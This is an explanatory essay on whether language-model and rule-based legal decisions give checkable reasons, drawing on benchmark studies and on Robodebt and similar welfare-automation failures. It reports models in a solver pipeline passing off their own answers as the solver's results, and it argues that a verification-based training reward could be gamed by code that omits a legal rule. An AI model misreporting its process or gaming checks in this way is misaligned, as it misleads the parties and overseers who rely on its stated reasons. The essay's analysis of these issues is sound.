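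GPT-5 reached the expected result in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges had reached it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and six other models scored between 50% and 92%. GPT-4.1, one of the two models that scored 50%, got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always chose the parties' home state. Someone who reviewed only its South Dakota decisions would have found no wrong results.

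Posner and Saran disagreed with the many readers of the first study who concluded that the machine was the better judge. They argued that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks it superior must also think that students make better judges than professionals. On their view, judges depart from rules to avoid unjust results, and this improves the law. The argument from the students is weak because students may apply a rule more reliably than a judge and still be worse at the rest of the job, which the experiment did not test. In the later paper, Posner and Saran leave open whether the machine is the better judge. They also doubt that all the South Dakota "errors" were errors, because the standard lets a court consider other connections to a state.

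A fair procedure requires judges to admit when they depart from a rule, whether or not they should depart from it. The judges in the accident case seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of decisions when the law called for it in 46%. Most of their opinions did not mention how the cap would affect the plaintiff's damages. If a judge ignored the cap because she thought it unjust, without saying so, the defendant would owe $500,000 more and have no statement of her real reason to challenge on appeal.

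### Does the cited authority matter to the verdict?

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) keeps the facts of a case fixed and changes the legal provision being applied. In its example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without his consent. A model should probably find a violation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

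Researchers tested seven models that anyone can download. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 67 to 100% of answers. But when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated authority, the verdict changed in only 30 to 77% of human rights and US Supreme Court cases and 43 to 50% of contract cases. Some of these changes may be noise, because rewording a human rights question changed 14 to 23% of verdicts.

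An unchanged verdict can be correct. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the same facts may breach neither article, and they regard cases in which the two correct answers differ as the better test. Their most striking figures, changes of 0 to 22%, come from a task in which they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and asked for the court's holding. The surrounding passage stayed the same, so a careful lawyer would often have given the same answer too. The study still shows that a correct citation is poor evidence that the cited authority affected the verdict.

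Language models sometimes cite authorities that do not exist. Posner and Saran cite a 2024 test by Dahl and colleagues in which models produced false information in 58 to 88% of legal queries. Those models are long out of date, and GPT-5 invented nothing in the accident case, where it had the full text of every source it needed. Courts still receive filings with invented citations, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. A party can expose an invented case by looking it up, but it is harder to challenge the citation of a real precedent that had no effect on the result, because nothing in the text is false.

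### Exceptions to exceptions

Reasons also mislead when the model has misapplied the law. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on statutes and contracts whose exceptions have exceptions of their own. Their 225 cases cover two requirements for British naturalisation, an insurance policy and an invented statute on spacecraft crews, which contains this rule:

```
A crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot licence
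├─ UNLESS aged 60 or over
│  └─ but this exception does not cover orbital missions
└─ UNLESS she has 1,000 flight hours, whatever her age or mission
```

An applicant aged 59 with 1,000 hours of experience needs no licence. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected her in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experience as dependent on age. Opus 4.6 failed seven of the 68 spacecraft cases. It also failed all ten further runs of each of those seven, so a majority vote would not have helped. Every mistake in this first round denied a person something they were entitled to. When the prompt stressed the exemptions, wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model approved 20 applicants who did not qualify.

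| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | 20 harder insurance cases, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68/68 | – | 19/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 68/68 | 18/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61/68 | 67/68 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62/68 | 60/68 | 19/20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51/68 | – | – |

GPT-5.4 also solved all 20 of the harder cases when set to reason briefly before answering. Simpson and colleagues recommend a rule engine instead, which their company, Aethis, deploys. The engine scored 100%, but the benchmark took its correct answers from the engine's own rules. They report that the best models had closed most of the gap by April, and withdrew an earlier finding that they could not reproduce.

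The instability matters more for fairness than the scores, which newer models have surpassed. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 changed between March and April, although their names and the prompts stayed the same. If an appeal body reran in April a case that was refused in March, it might get an approval with equally fluent reasons. OpenAI had meanwhile withdrawn GPT-5.3, so nobody could repeat its tests. Anyone who wants to check whether a stated reason actually led to the decision needs the model that produced it.

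Simpson and colleagues scored the answers but not the explanations, which their format placed after the verdict. A refusal might truthfully tell the applicant that she has no licence, or falsely tell her that only people over 60 are exempt. The false statement would help her more, because she could see from it that the exemption had been misread.

### Long calculations and irrelevant facts

Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026), in *OpenExempt*, tested 13 models on US bankruptcy law with a benchmark of 9,765 problems. People who go bankrupt may keep some property, for example a vehicle up to $4,450 in value. The model has to work out which state's law applies from where the debtor has lived, match each possession to the available exemptions, and share out the limits so as to protect as much as possible. On that last step, where 1 is a complete and correct answer, some of the scores were:

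| Model | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| o3 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

No model scored above 0.63 on any advanced task. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how well current models perform, but two of the diagnostic tests are still informative.

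In one, the researchers added opinions without legal force and irrelevant facts, such as a savings account in the debtor's name that really belonged to a nephew. The three strongest models largely ignored these additions on the easier tasks, but on the hardest task they substantially lowered the scores of all the reasoning models. A tester who finds that Ana's occupation makes no difference in a simple deposit claim therefore cannot assume the same for a complicated one.

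In the other, the models received correct answers to the earlier steps. This usually made the remaining steps easier, but four of the six reasoning models got worse at calculating how much property remained unprotected. Servantez and colleagues suspect that training had accustomed these models to working through a problem from the beginning. Whatever the cause, a correct list of steps above a result does not mean that the model used those steps as a lawyer would.

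### True reasons that do not help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how 20 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, explained refusals made by a rule-based program. In one case, the program refused a family's application for public housing. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly explained that the family's assets exceeded the $100,000 limit. But the family also owned a suitable home, which was a separate ground for refusal. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again.

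Among explanations that gave one correct reason in full, 37% cited nothing that the person could change to reverse the decision. The most advanced models did much better, citing enough to reverse 92 to 99% of refusals that had several grounds. However, reasoning models often failed when there were four or more grounds. Asking for every applicable rule improved most of the open models' results.

The handwritten texts in the Dutch police system have the same weakness, so it is not limited to language models. Because of this weakness, an explanation can pass a test of faithfulness and still not help the person who has to act on it. Arunkumar V found that when a language model was asked whether the stated reasons were correct, it approved nearly every explanation. A strong model detected the problem when asked whether acting on the reasons would work.

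### Do judges rationalise too?

Human reasons also fare badly in these experiments. Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges in the war crimes case, but none of them mentioned it. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their decision, which GPT-4o never did in 100 runs, though the judges had only an hour. In his lecture, Posner spoke of an "official story" of judging, which differs from how judges really decide. Models learn from the official story, so it is unsurprising that they reproduce it. If the law accepts such reasons from judges, it may seem unfair to expect more of a program, and Babic and colleagues' argument about appeal courts supports this view.

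This reply defeats any demand that written reasons disclose every influence on a decision, since no court could meet such a demand. Programs even have one advantage over judges, because a tester can give a model the same case 25 times with one fact changed, whereas a judge would remember the first version. The experiments on judges show only that sympathy affected some members of a group, not which ones. But a model's testability helps a litigant only if someone with access to that model tests it.

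The comparison is weaker for correcting errors. The law has always had safeguards besides written reasons against influences that judges leave unstated. It disqualifies judges with an interest in the case, has several judges sit together, and sends appeals to different judges, whose prejudices are not identical. If the trial court and the appeal court consult the same model, the same hidden influence may determine both decisions. Posner and Saran doubt that a model can replicate the variety of outlooks among judges. They also observe that a model that perfectly imitated human judges would decide on unstated grounds and then write formal reasons, and they find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that.

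A party learns least from the written reasons in close cases. Posner told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," but a model's answer can also be arbitrary. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same questions about which side should win a legal dispute. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The losing party sees the reasons from only one run and can't tell from them that the next run might have gone the other way.

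## Can formal rules and arguments make a language model's reasons checkable?

A hybrid system, in which a language model handles the text and a conventional program draws the conclusion, can remove some of this arbitrariness. The program always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone who has the inputs and the rules can repeat its steps. How much this helps a losing party depends on which tasks are left to the language model.

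The program also has to actually run. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from real non-disclosure agreements into logical formulas. A solver, which works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then determined whether a given statement followed from the clause. All five models were more accurate in another version, where they were told to produce the solver's answer themselves. But they often reported a definite answer as if it came from the solver when the real solver's result left the question open. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% with invalid inputs excluded). A party can't tell the solver's answer from one the model produced itself, so she needs the solver's own log.

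### People write the rules

*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) describes a hybrid built for the *actio pauliana*, a claim in Dutch insolvency law that lets the insolvency practitioner who takes over a bankrupt company's property cancel earlier transactions that harmed the creditors. For example, a director might sell himself the company car a few months before the bankruptcy and, instead of paying, deduct the price from a loan he says he made to the company. He then recovers his claim in full at the other creditors' expense.

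The researchers wrote the relevant articles of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act in Catala, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. In simplified form, the rules are:

```
The transaction is avoidable
├─ the debtor performed a legal act                     [facts]
├─ the act was voluntary                                [cases]
├─ it harmed the creditors as a group                   [cases]
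├─ the debtor knew or should have known this            [cases]
│  └─ OR the law presumes it, because the act was of a
│     suspect type, less than a year before bankruptcy  [cases, dates]
└─ the other party knew or should have known this too,
   unless it gave nothing in return                     [cases, facts]
```

A language model supplies everything in brackets. One routine extracts the dates and simple facts from the file. Three others decide whether the open-textured terms apply, each after retrieving similar judgments from a collection of 846. They return true or false with a written explanation, and deciding knowledge alone requires eight such answers. The Catala code then combines the answers. In the director's case, the sale was voluntary because nothing obliged him to make it, and the law presumes knowledge because the sale took place within a year of the bankruptcy.

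Boven and colleagues tested three models on just ten hard cases, mostly from a journal that publishes noteworthy judgments. GPT-5.5 got seven verdicts right, Gemini 3.5 Flash six or seven depending on how many judgments it retrieved, and Mistral Medium 3.5 six. More worryingly, when the models answered "true" to an individual question about knowledge, they were right only 7 to 16% of the time. Some of the correct verdicts may therefore rest on wrong findings, though the system at least lists those findings separately.

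Retrieving judgments had no clear effect on accuracy. In one case, GPT-5.5 classified a payment as voluntary without any judgments, then reached the same conclusion when given five and cited one of them. The citation was real and relevant, and a party could look it up. But the cited judgment probably did not cause the finding, so doubts about whether purely text-based systems give faithful explanations also apply to the explanations attached to each input.

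One of the ten cases, *JOR 2014/78*, contained two errors that a party would find in different ways. The debtor had acted in 2005 and went bankrupt in 2009, but Mistral's explanation relied on the presumption of knowledge, as if the two events were less than a year apart. Catala compared the dates and correctly rejected the presumption, but the explanation stayed the same. The output therefore paired a verdict that the transaction stood with an explanation based on the debtor's presumed knowledge. Anyone who read both dates could spot this error.

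However, that mistake did not decide the case. All three models found the debtor's knowledge unproven, while the court had treated it as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it. The Catala rules have no input for whether a party disputed a point. Carneades would have represented the debtor's knowledge as an assumption. A practitioner who had been at the hearing could still object if someone showed him the list of inputs, which included "debtor knew: false".

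### The model writes the rules

Converting a section of tax law into code by hand takes hours, and the French tax code has about 3,500 pages, according to Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*. They tested whether language models could do the work. They took 591 provisions, each paired with its human translation, from published Catala code for French taxes and benefits, and set aside 89 for the final test. The model received the text of a provision and the definitions its code could use.

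GPT-4.1's training data probably contained no Catala, and without examples in the prompt, only 2.2% of its Catala code had valid syntax. With 16 examples, 88.8% did. Two smaller models that the researchers trained on the data reached 93.3%.

Valid syntax means that a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, finds no errors. A rule for people under 30 and a rule for people over 30 would both pass. The other scores measured how closely the code resembled the human version rather than whether it was correct. In one case the model lost marks for ending a period "on or before 30 April" where the human programmer had written "before 1 May", which means the same.

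A provision setting the minimum wage in Mayotte, a French overseas department, at 8.70 euros an hour shows how an error can pass these checks. The provision contains no dates. The human version applies this amount from May to December 2023, but the best model filled in January to April. The model's code was grammatical and scored 95.1% on one measure of similarity.

Suppose an authority used this code to calculate a benefit for February 2023. If the program also contained the correct rule for February, both rules would apply and Catala would stop with a conflict error. Otherwise it would use 8.70 euros and cite the provision. A claimant who compared the amount with the cited text would find that they matched, and would have to look up when the provision took effect to discover the error. A better test would compare the code with the law in force on each date, but *Grading Executable Legal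 Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that research on generating Catala has used reference code instead.

Another mistake was more obvious but less dangerous. Under French law, people who sublet part of their home lose their housing benefit unless the subtenant is under 30 or belongs to certain groups of elderly or disabled people. The model left out this exception, but its code was also ungrammatical, so it could not have run and denied anyone the benefit. The human-written version of this article also seems to contain an error. As printed, it accepts subtenants over 30 instead of under 30, so a model that got the age right would have lost marks.

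Lorenzo and colleagues suggest the code as a first draft for lawyers and programmers, and do not claim that anyone could use it as it is. Newer models do much better on easier material. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had GPT-6 turn 26 US tax forms and their instructions into code, with a separate function for each box on a form. The first version calculated 95% of the test returns for 2025 correctly. The researchers then ran the code on a different set of returns, and had the model rewrite the functions whose results were wrong. The repaired code got every test return right, although accountants had written those returns independently and the model had never seen them. When GPT-6 calculated the returns without writing code, it got at most 66% right.

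Tax forms are easier to encode than statutes because officials have already turned the law into steps. Even so, the returns used for the repairs exercised only 44% of the code's branches. Han and colleagues also compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the human versions. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Six of the differences were the model's errors. In one, a missing colon in a label kept the program from ever counting a spouse as 65 or older. The seventh was a human error, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. Every box has its own function, so a couple who could not read the code could still see that the box for age exemptions contained the wrong number.

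A model can also write a new program for every case. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave models a statute and a set of facts and asked for a Prolog program that combined them. On the hardest tax calculations, the best score was 44.4%. The models dated from 2025, so the score matters less than the kind of error. Many of the programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Writing a new program for each case is also less fair than using a shared set of rules, because two claimants with the same facts could have their cases decided under different encodings of the same statute, and correcting one program would not help the next person.

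### The model reads the precedents

In the system that Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, call AAM-CBR, language models compare a new case with earlier ones, and a formal argumentation scheme computes the outcome. The scheme represents an earlier case as a set of factors and an outcome. It also needs a default outcome, which it treats as a case without any factors. Its rules are roughly these:

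- A case attacks a case with the opposite outcome if it has all of that case's factors and at least one more.
- The new case attacks every earlier case that has a factor the new case lacks.
- The default outcome stands if it belongs to Dung's grounded extension. Otherwise the result is the opposite.

The researchers illustrate this with credit card applications:

| Application | Factors | Outcome |
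|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | limited credit history | rejected |
| Case 2 | limited credit history, insufficient income, stable employment | approved |
| New | limited credit history, good relationship with the bank | undecided |

Case 2 does not apply because the new applicant has neither an insufficient income nor stable employment. Case 1 still applies, and the bank rejects the application whichever default it uses.

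Unlike CATO, the scheme ignores which side a factor favours, and this can produce perverse results. An applicant with a limited credit history, stable employment and a sufficient income has a stronger application than the one in Case 2. But the scheme rejects him, because Case 2 applies only when income is insufficient. Horty's result model would have required approval on the basis of Case 2. The reason for this rejection is bad even though every step of the scheme's inference can be checked.

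AAM-CBR leaves the earlier cases in ordinary prose, without an analyst's list of factors, and assigns a language model to each. That model receives the new case's factors and decides whether they cover everything relevant in the earlier case. If so, it lists the ones that appear there, and the scheme does the rest. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compared this with putting all the cases into one prompt. They used invented applications with randomly assigned outcomes and measured how often each method matched the scheme's correct answer. The results for GPT-4o, with rejection and approval as the default, were:

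| Factors in the new case | One prompt | One prompt explaining the scheme | AAM-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% / 60% | 64% / 54% | 24% / 46% |
| 8 | 46% / 62% | 52% / 48% | 74% / 66% |
| 10 | 18% / 80% | 28% / 44% | 98% / 96% |

The researchers conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows, but the experiment's design probably explains part of the improvement. There were only ten factors in total, so a new case with all ten covers every earlier case, and "yes" is always the right answer when the models are asked about coverage. A new case with six factors covers only about one earlier case in 16, and there the models said yes too often.

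Suppose that, in the example above, the model assigned to Case 2 wrongly decides that the case is relevant to the new applicant. Their only shared factor is a limited credit history, so the system records Case 2 as an approval with that single factor. If rejection is the default, this shortened case defeats the default and nothing defeats the shortened case, so the bank approves the application. With the outcomes reversed, the same mistake would turn an approval into a rejection.

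The reasons would then cite an earlier applicant with a limited credit history, without mentioning that person's stable employment. The new applicant could find the omission only by reading Case 2. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues count the privacy of the earlier cases as an advantage, which is understandable for a bank's customer files. In court, that privacy would be hard to reconcile with a party's right to see and answer the material before the judge.

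### Verified law as a training signal

Heydari and Leowald propose using the checking program to train the model as well. A language model would translate a provision into an extended version of Catala. A small, separate program called the kernel would check that the code combines the right kinds of values and satisfies certain constraints, and would run it on worked examples from legal commentaries. Code that passes every check would earn full marks, code that only combines values correctly would earn partial credit, and other code would earn nothing.

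The training method, GRPO, has the model write several versions of each provision and compares their scores:

> advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If partial credit is 0.5 and four versions score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes code like the first version more likely and code like the last less likely, without needing a lawyer to grade each attempt.

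The kernel checks the code against the tests and constraints it has been given, not against the law. Heydari and Leowald are therefore too optimistic when they argue that a model cannot game this reward, because the kernel never certifies a false proof. One of their examples is the German rules on deadlines. If someone receives a notice on Saturday 31 January 2026 and has one month to respond, the period ends on 28 February, because there is no 31 February. That day is also a Saturday, so section 193 of the German Civil Code extends the deadline to Monday 2 March.

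Suppose the model's code omits section 193. The kernel would still prove that no deadline falls before the notice or before the unextended date, and the code would pass every check unless a worked example ends on a weekend or holiday. A person who responds on 2 March would then receive a correct calculation under section 188 and a refusal for lateness. A German lawyer would probably notice the omission, but many people without a lawyer would not.

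For vague terms, the kernel would check only the structure of the argument. Under US constitutional law, for instance, whether Congress may regulate an activity can depend on five questions, including whether the activity is economic. The kernel would reject an analysis that skipped one of them, which would help a party whose argument a judge might otherwise overlook. But a model could answer all five badly and still pass.

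Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that an encoding may be wrong and that they have not compared their design with existing systems. They cite Lorenzo's 88.8% as evidence that the translation is feasible, but that figure concerns only grammar. When Dou and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, its Prolog improved, but it still could not solve the tasks reliably. Han and colleagues provide better support, although they used failed tests to repair code rather than to train a model.

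In the proposal, a language model also writes the final explanation after the kernel has finished. Heydari and Leowald point out that errors in the explanation therefore cannot affect the result. But a party uses the explanation to decide whether to appeal, and Mistral's text about the 2005 transaction shows how much an explanation can differ from what the program did.

### What a party can check

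The traced errors differ most in what someone would need in order to find them:

| What the language model does | Error | What a party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions for human-written rules | treats an inadequately disputed fact as unproven | the list of answers, and knowledge of the hearing |
| Writes the rules | applies the right wage to the wrong months | the date the provision took effect |
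| Reads the precedents | omits a decisive fact from an earlier case | the text of that case |
| Writes rules after training on verified ones | leaves out the extension for weekends | knowledge that the extension exists |

Human-written rules seem best for contested decisions, because a party can usually judge a finding about her own case more easily than an encoding of the law. All four arrangements let her check the inference. She can change one answer, rerun the program and learn for certain whether the result changes, which she cannot do with a language model alone.

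But the parties can still dispute the answers themselves. In *JOR 2026/137*, another of Boven and colleagues' cases, money had passed through the debtor to a third party. Gemini and GPT-5.5 cited the same 2014 judgment but gave opposite answers on whether this had harmed the creditors. Gemini applied the judgment by analogy, because the payment left less money for the creditors. GPT-5.5 distinguished it, because the payment only corrected a bank's mistake, and the court also found no harm. Catala would have drawn a valid conclusion from either answer. A party who loses on this point needs to know why one reading was chosen over the other, and the formal rules cannot explain that.

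Some disputed premises may not appear in the documents. One contract allowed the recipient of confidential information to use it solely for the purpose of its disclosure. Many lawyers would infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Strictly, this does not follow, because the clause leaves open whether the agreement states that purpose. Language models tend to fill such gaps without marking what they add, and Wang and colleagues found that some translations added obligations that were not in the contract. They suggest having the solver identify the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, so that a lawyer can accept or reject each one. In a court case, both parties should see that list before the decision, since one side may dispute an assumption that the other considers harmless.

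## What happens when the law is encoded wrongly?

An error in encoding a statute harms everyone to whom the rule applies, whereas a clerk's misreading harms only the people whose files the clerk handles. The program's trace also looks equally orderly in every case. The best-documented example is Robodebt, a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its central rule was simple arithmetic that was easy to check, but it had no basis in the statute.

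### The averaging formula

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, income generally counts in the fortnight in which a person first earns or receives it, and reduces their income support payment for that fortnight. Recipients therefore reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported paying each worker over a year or part of a year.

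Robodebt compared the two sets of figures. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), prepared for a test case, describes the version in use from 2017:

1. The department took the person's total income from the tax records and multiplied it by the share of the year in which she had received benefits. If the result differed from the income she had reported, it wrote to her.
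2. If she did not explain the difference, an official used software to spread the total evenly over the period of employment and recalculate every benefit payment.

As a formula, the second step looks like this:

```
averaged income = total income ÷ days in the period × 14
debt = sum over all fortnights of
       (benefit paid − benefit due on averaged income)
```

Suppose Leo, a casual warehouse worker, earns $1,000 a fortnight in the first half of the tax year. His shifts then stop, though he stays on the employer's books. He claims a benefit for the second half and truthfully reports no income. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

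| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | – | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | – | $300 |
| Alleged overpayment | – | $200 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayments add up to $2,600, although Leo owes nothing. The formula assigns half his wages to months when he had no work. It gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but many people claim benefits because their pay has changed. An expert who reported to the later Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

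Deanna Amato, who brought the test case, was a student who earned $24,811 from a café job in the 2011–12 tax year. The department divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. It substituted that figure for the earnings she had reported and concluded that it had overpaid her by $2,924.28. When it obtained her real pay records in 2019, it found that it had overpaid her by only $1.48, in one fortnight, and underpaid her by $486.64 in two others. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the department told her only about the $1.48, which it waived.

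In March 2019, before that review, the department had sent Amato a schedule of its calculations for each fortnight. The schedule accurately showed how the department had calculated the debt, but it did not justify the debt, because the Act did not allow officials to treat an annual average as a fortnight's income. Her lawyers pointed out that the Act permits apportionment for specific purposes, none of which applied to her. In Catala the problem would have been hard to miss, because there was no paragraph of the Act to put above the averaging formula.

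### Who had to prove the debt

Under the Act, an overpayment is a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one, so the government had to establish that Amato was not entitled to the money. The department told officials in its manual to calculate her earnings from "suitable information". Averaged tax data could qualify, but the income she had reported at the time could qualify only if someone had verified it. If the official telephoned twice without success, the averaged figure was enough to raise a debt, usually with a penalty.

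Her lawyers argued that this reversed the burden of proof. In PROLEG's terms, the overpayment should have been a condition for the department to prove. Robodebt instead made correct reporting an exception that the recipient had to prove, sometimes five years or more after the event. The Royal Commission's findings, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describe how officials had previously examined the file and used their legal powers to question employers. The department still had those powers. After Amato sued, it wrote to her employer and her bank, and both replied within two weeks.

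She had no chance to prove anything before the department raised the debt. The department sent its letters to an address she had left three years earlier, and kept writing there after one came back marked "return to sender". She learned of the debt in January 2019, when her accountant told her that the government had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87.

### Scale and correction

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

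The software did what the department wanted, so the programmers should not be blamed. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, but the department continued to use it.

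The tribunal's decisions show that an ordinary appeal does little about an encoding error, because cancelling one person's debt leaves the formula in place for everyone else. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions that contain significant conclusions of law, and that the department bring such cases to the attention of senior officials.

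The courts became involved late and never held a full trial. In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case, and a judge made orders that both sides had agreed to. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the orders stated that the official had "no probative material" to support the assumption of equal earnings. This made the conclusion that Amato owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", according to the orders quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. The government also accepted that it had acted unlawfully when it added a penalty and seized her refund.

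A class action that began the same month ended in a settlement of about $112 million, which the court approved in 2021. The Royal Commission then brought to light thousands of documents that supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to that possibility. In June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 orders and approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million on top of the first. He thought it would have been easy to hold the government liable for its officials' conduct, but harder to prove what each official had known. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether the officials committed misfeasance in public office.

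The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors, because key admissions would have been inadmissible in a criminal trial. Both findings concern deception, and nobody has been held personally accountable for adopting a formula that did not match the Act. This suggests that existing accountability rules work better for lies than for errors in encoding the law.

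The Royal Commission also recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, open their business rules to independent experts and give people a clear path to review. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### Idaho's budgets and Michigan's fraud findings

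Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that allows adults with developmental disabilities to live outside institutions, and a statistical "budget tool" set the amount for each person. In 2011 many budgets fell, and the notices gave the new figure without explaining the reduction. When people asked for the formula, the state replied that it was a trade secret, whereas Amato could see the arithmetic once she asked about the debt.

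In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ordered Idaho to restore the earlier budgets until it sent adequate notices, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2015. The lawsuit also forced the state to reveal how it had built the tool. Officials had thrown out about two thirds of the records they collected because so much data was missing or unreliable. In 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process and required the state to correct it and test it regularly. The state agreed in a later settlement to develop a replacement. Better notices alone would not have been enough, since nobody could have given a good reason for the budget figures.

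Michigan went further and used a program, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS searched unemployment claims for discrepancies and decided many cases without human involvement. People found guilty had to repay the benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* alleged that one of the program's tests spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter and treated the resulting mismatch as evidence of fraud. The alleged error is the same as Robodebt's, except that Robodebt averaged earnings over a longer period and inferred a debt rather than fraud.

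The state's first review covered about 22,000 fully automated fraud findings, and 93% were wrong. In the final count, the error rate was 85% for about 40,000 automated findings and 44% for about 22,600 that involved staff.

MiDAS had sent the claimants questionnaires to get their side. One question was whether they had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits, but it did not identify the information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended, and the system counted a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit allowed the *Cahoo* claimants to sue agency officials, because the right to notice and a hearing was already clearly established. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from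 the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million.

### Why a bare result is not notice

A right to be heard, like a right of appeal, is of little use to a person who does not know the basis for the decision. A claimant in Michigan who was asked whether she had lied could only deny it. Someone in Idaho who received a new budget figure could reply that it was too low, but not that the tool had wrongly assessed her need for supervision at night.

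Robodebt's first letter was more informative, since it listed the dates of employment and the earnings from the tax records, and warned that the department might apply them to the person's record. It asked the recipient to check the earnings but did not explain that the department would average them even if the recipient agreed with the figure. Leo did earn $13,000 that year, so he would have honestly agreed, and the department would have wrongly inferred a debt from his average income.

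An adequate notice to Leo could have been short:

> Your employer reported paying you $13,000 between July and June. We have assumed that you earned $500 of this every fortnight. You told us that you earned nothing from January to June. If that is correct, you do not owe this debt.

Leo could answer this without a lawyer. The department would also have had to put its assumption in writing, where an official or a tribunal might have asked which section of the Act allowed it. The fortnightly schedule that Amato received had all the numbers but did not identify that section. Seven weeks later she agreed to a repayment plan, and she did not sue until June. A notice therefore needs the operative fact, the legal rule and the step that connects them. How much of this people can legally demand varies by country.

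### Comparing independent encodings

Authorities can look for errors before anyone receives a notice, for example by having two teams encode the same law separately and comparing the results. A mistake by one team will usually show up as a difference, because the other team is unlikely to make the same one. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites a French example in which Merigoux and colleagues wrote the rules for family benefits in Catala and compared their results with those of existing programs. Their results matched the official simulator's but revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, a widely used open-source model of taxes and benefits.

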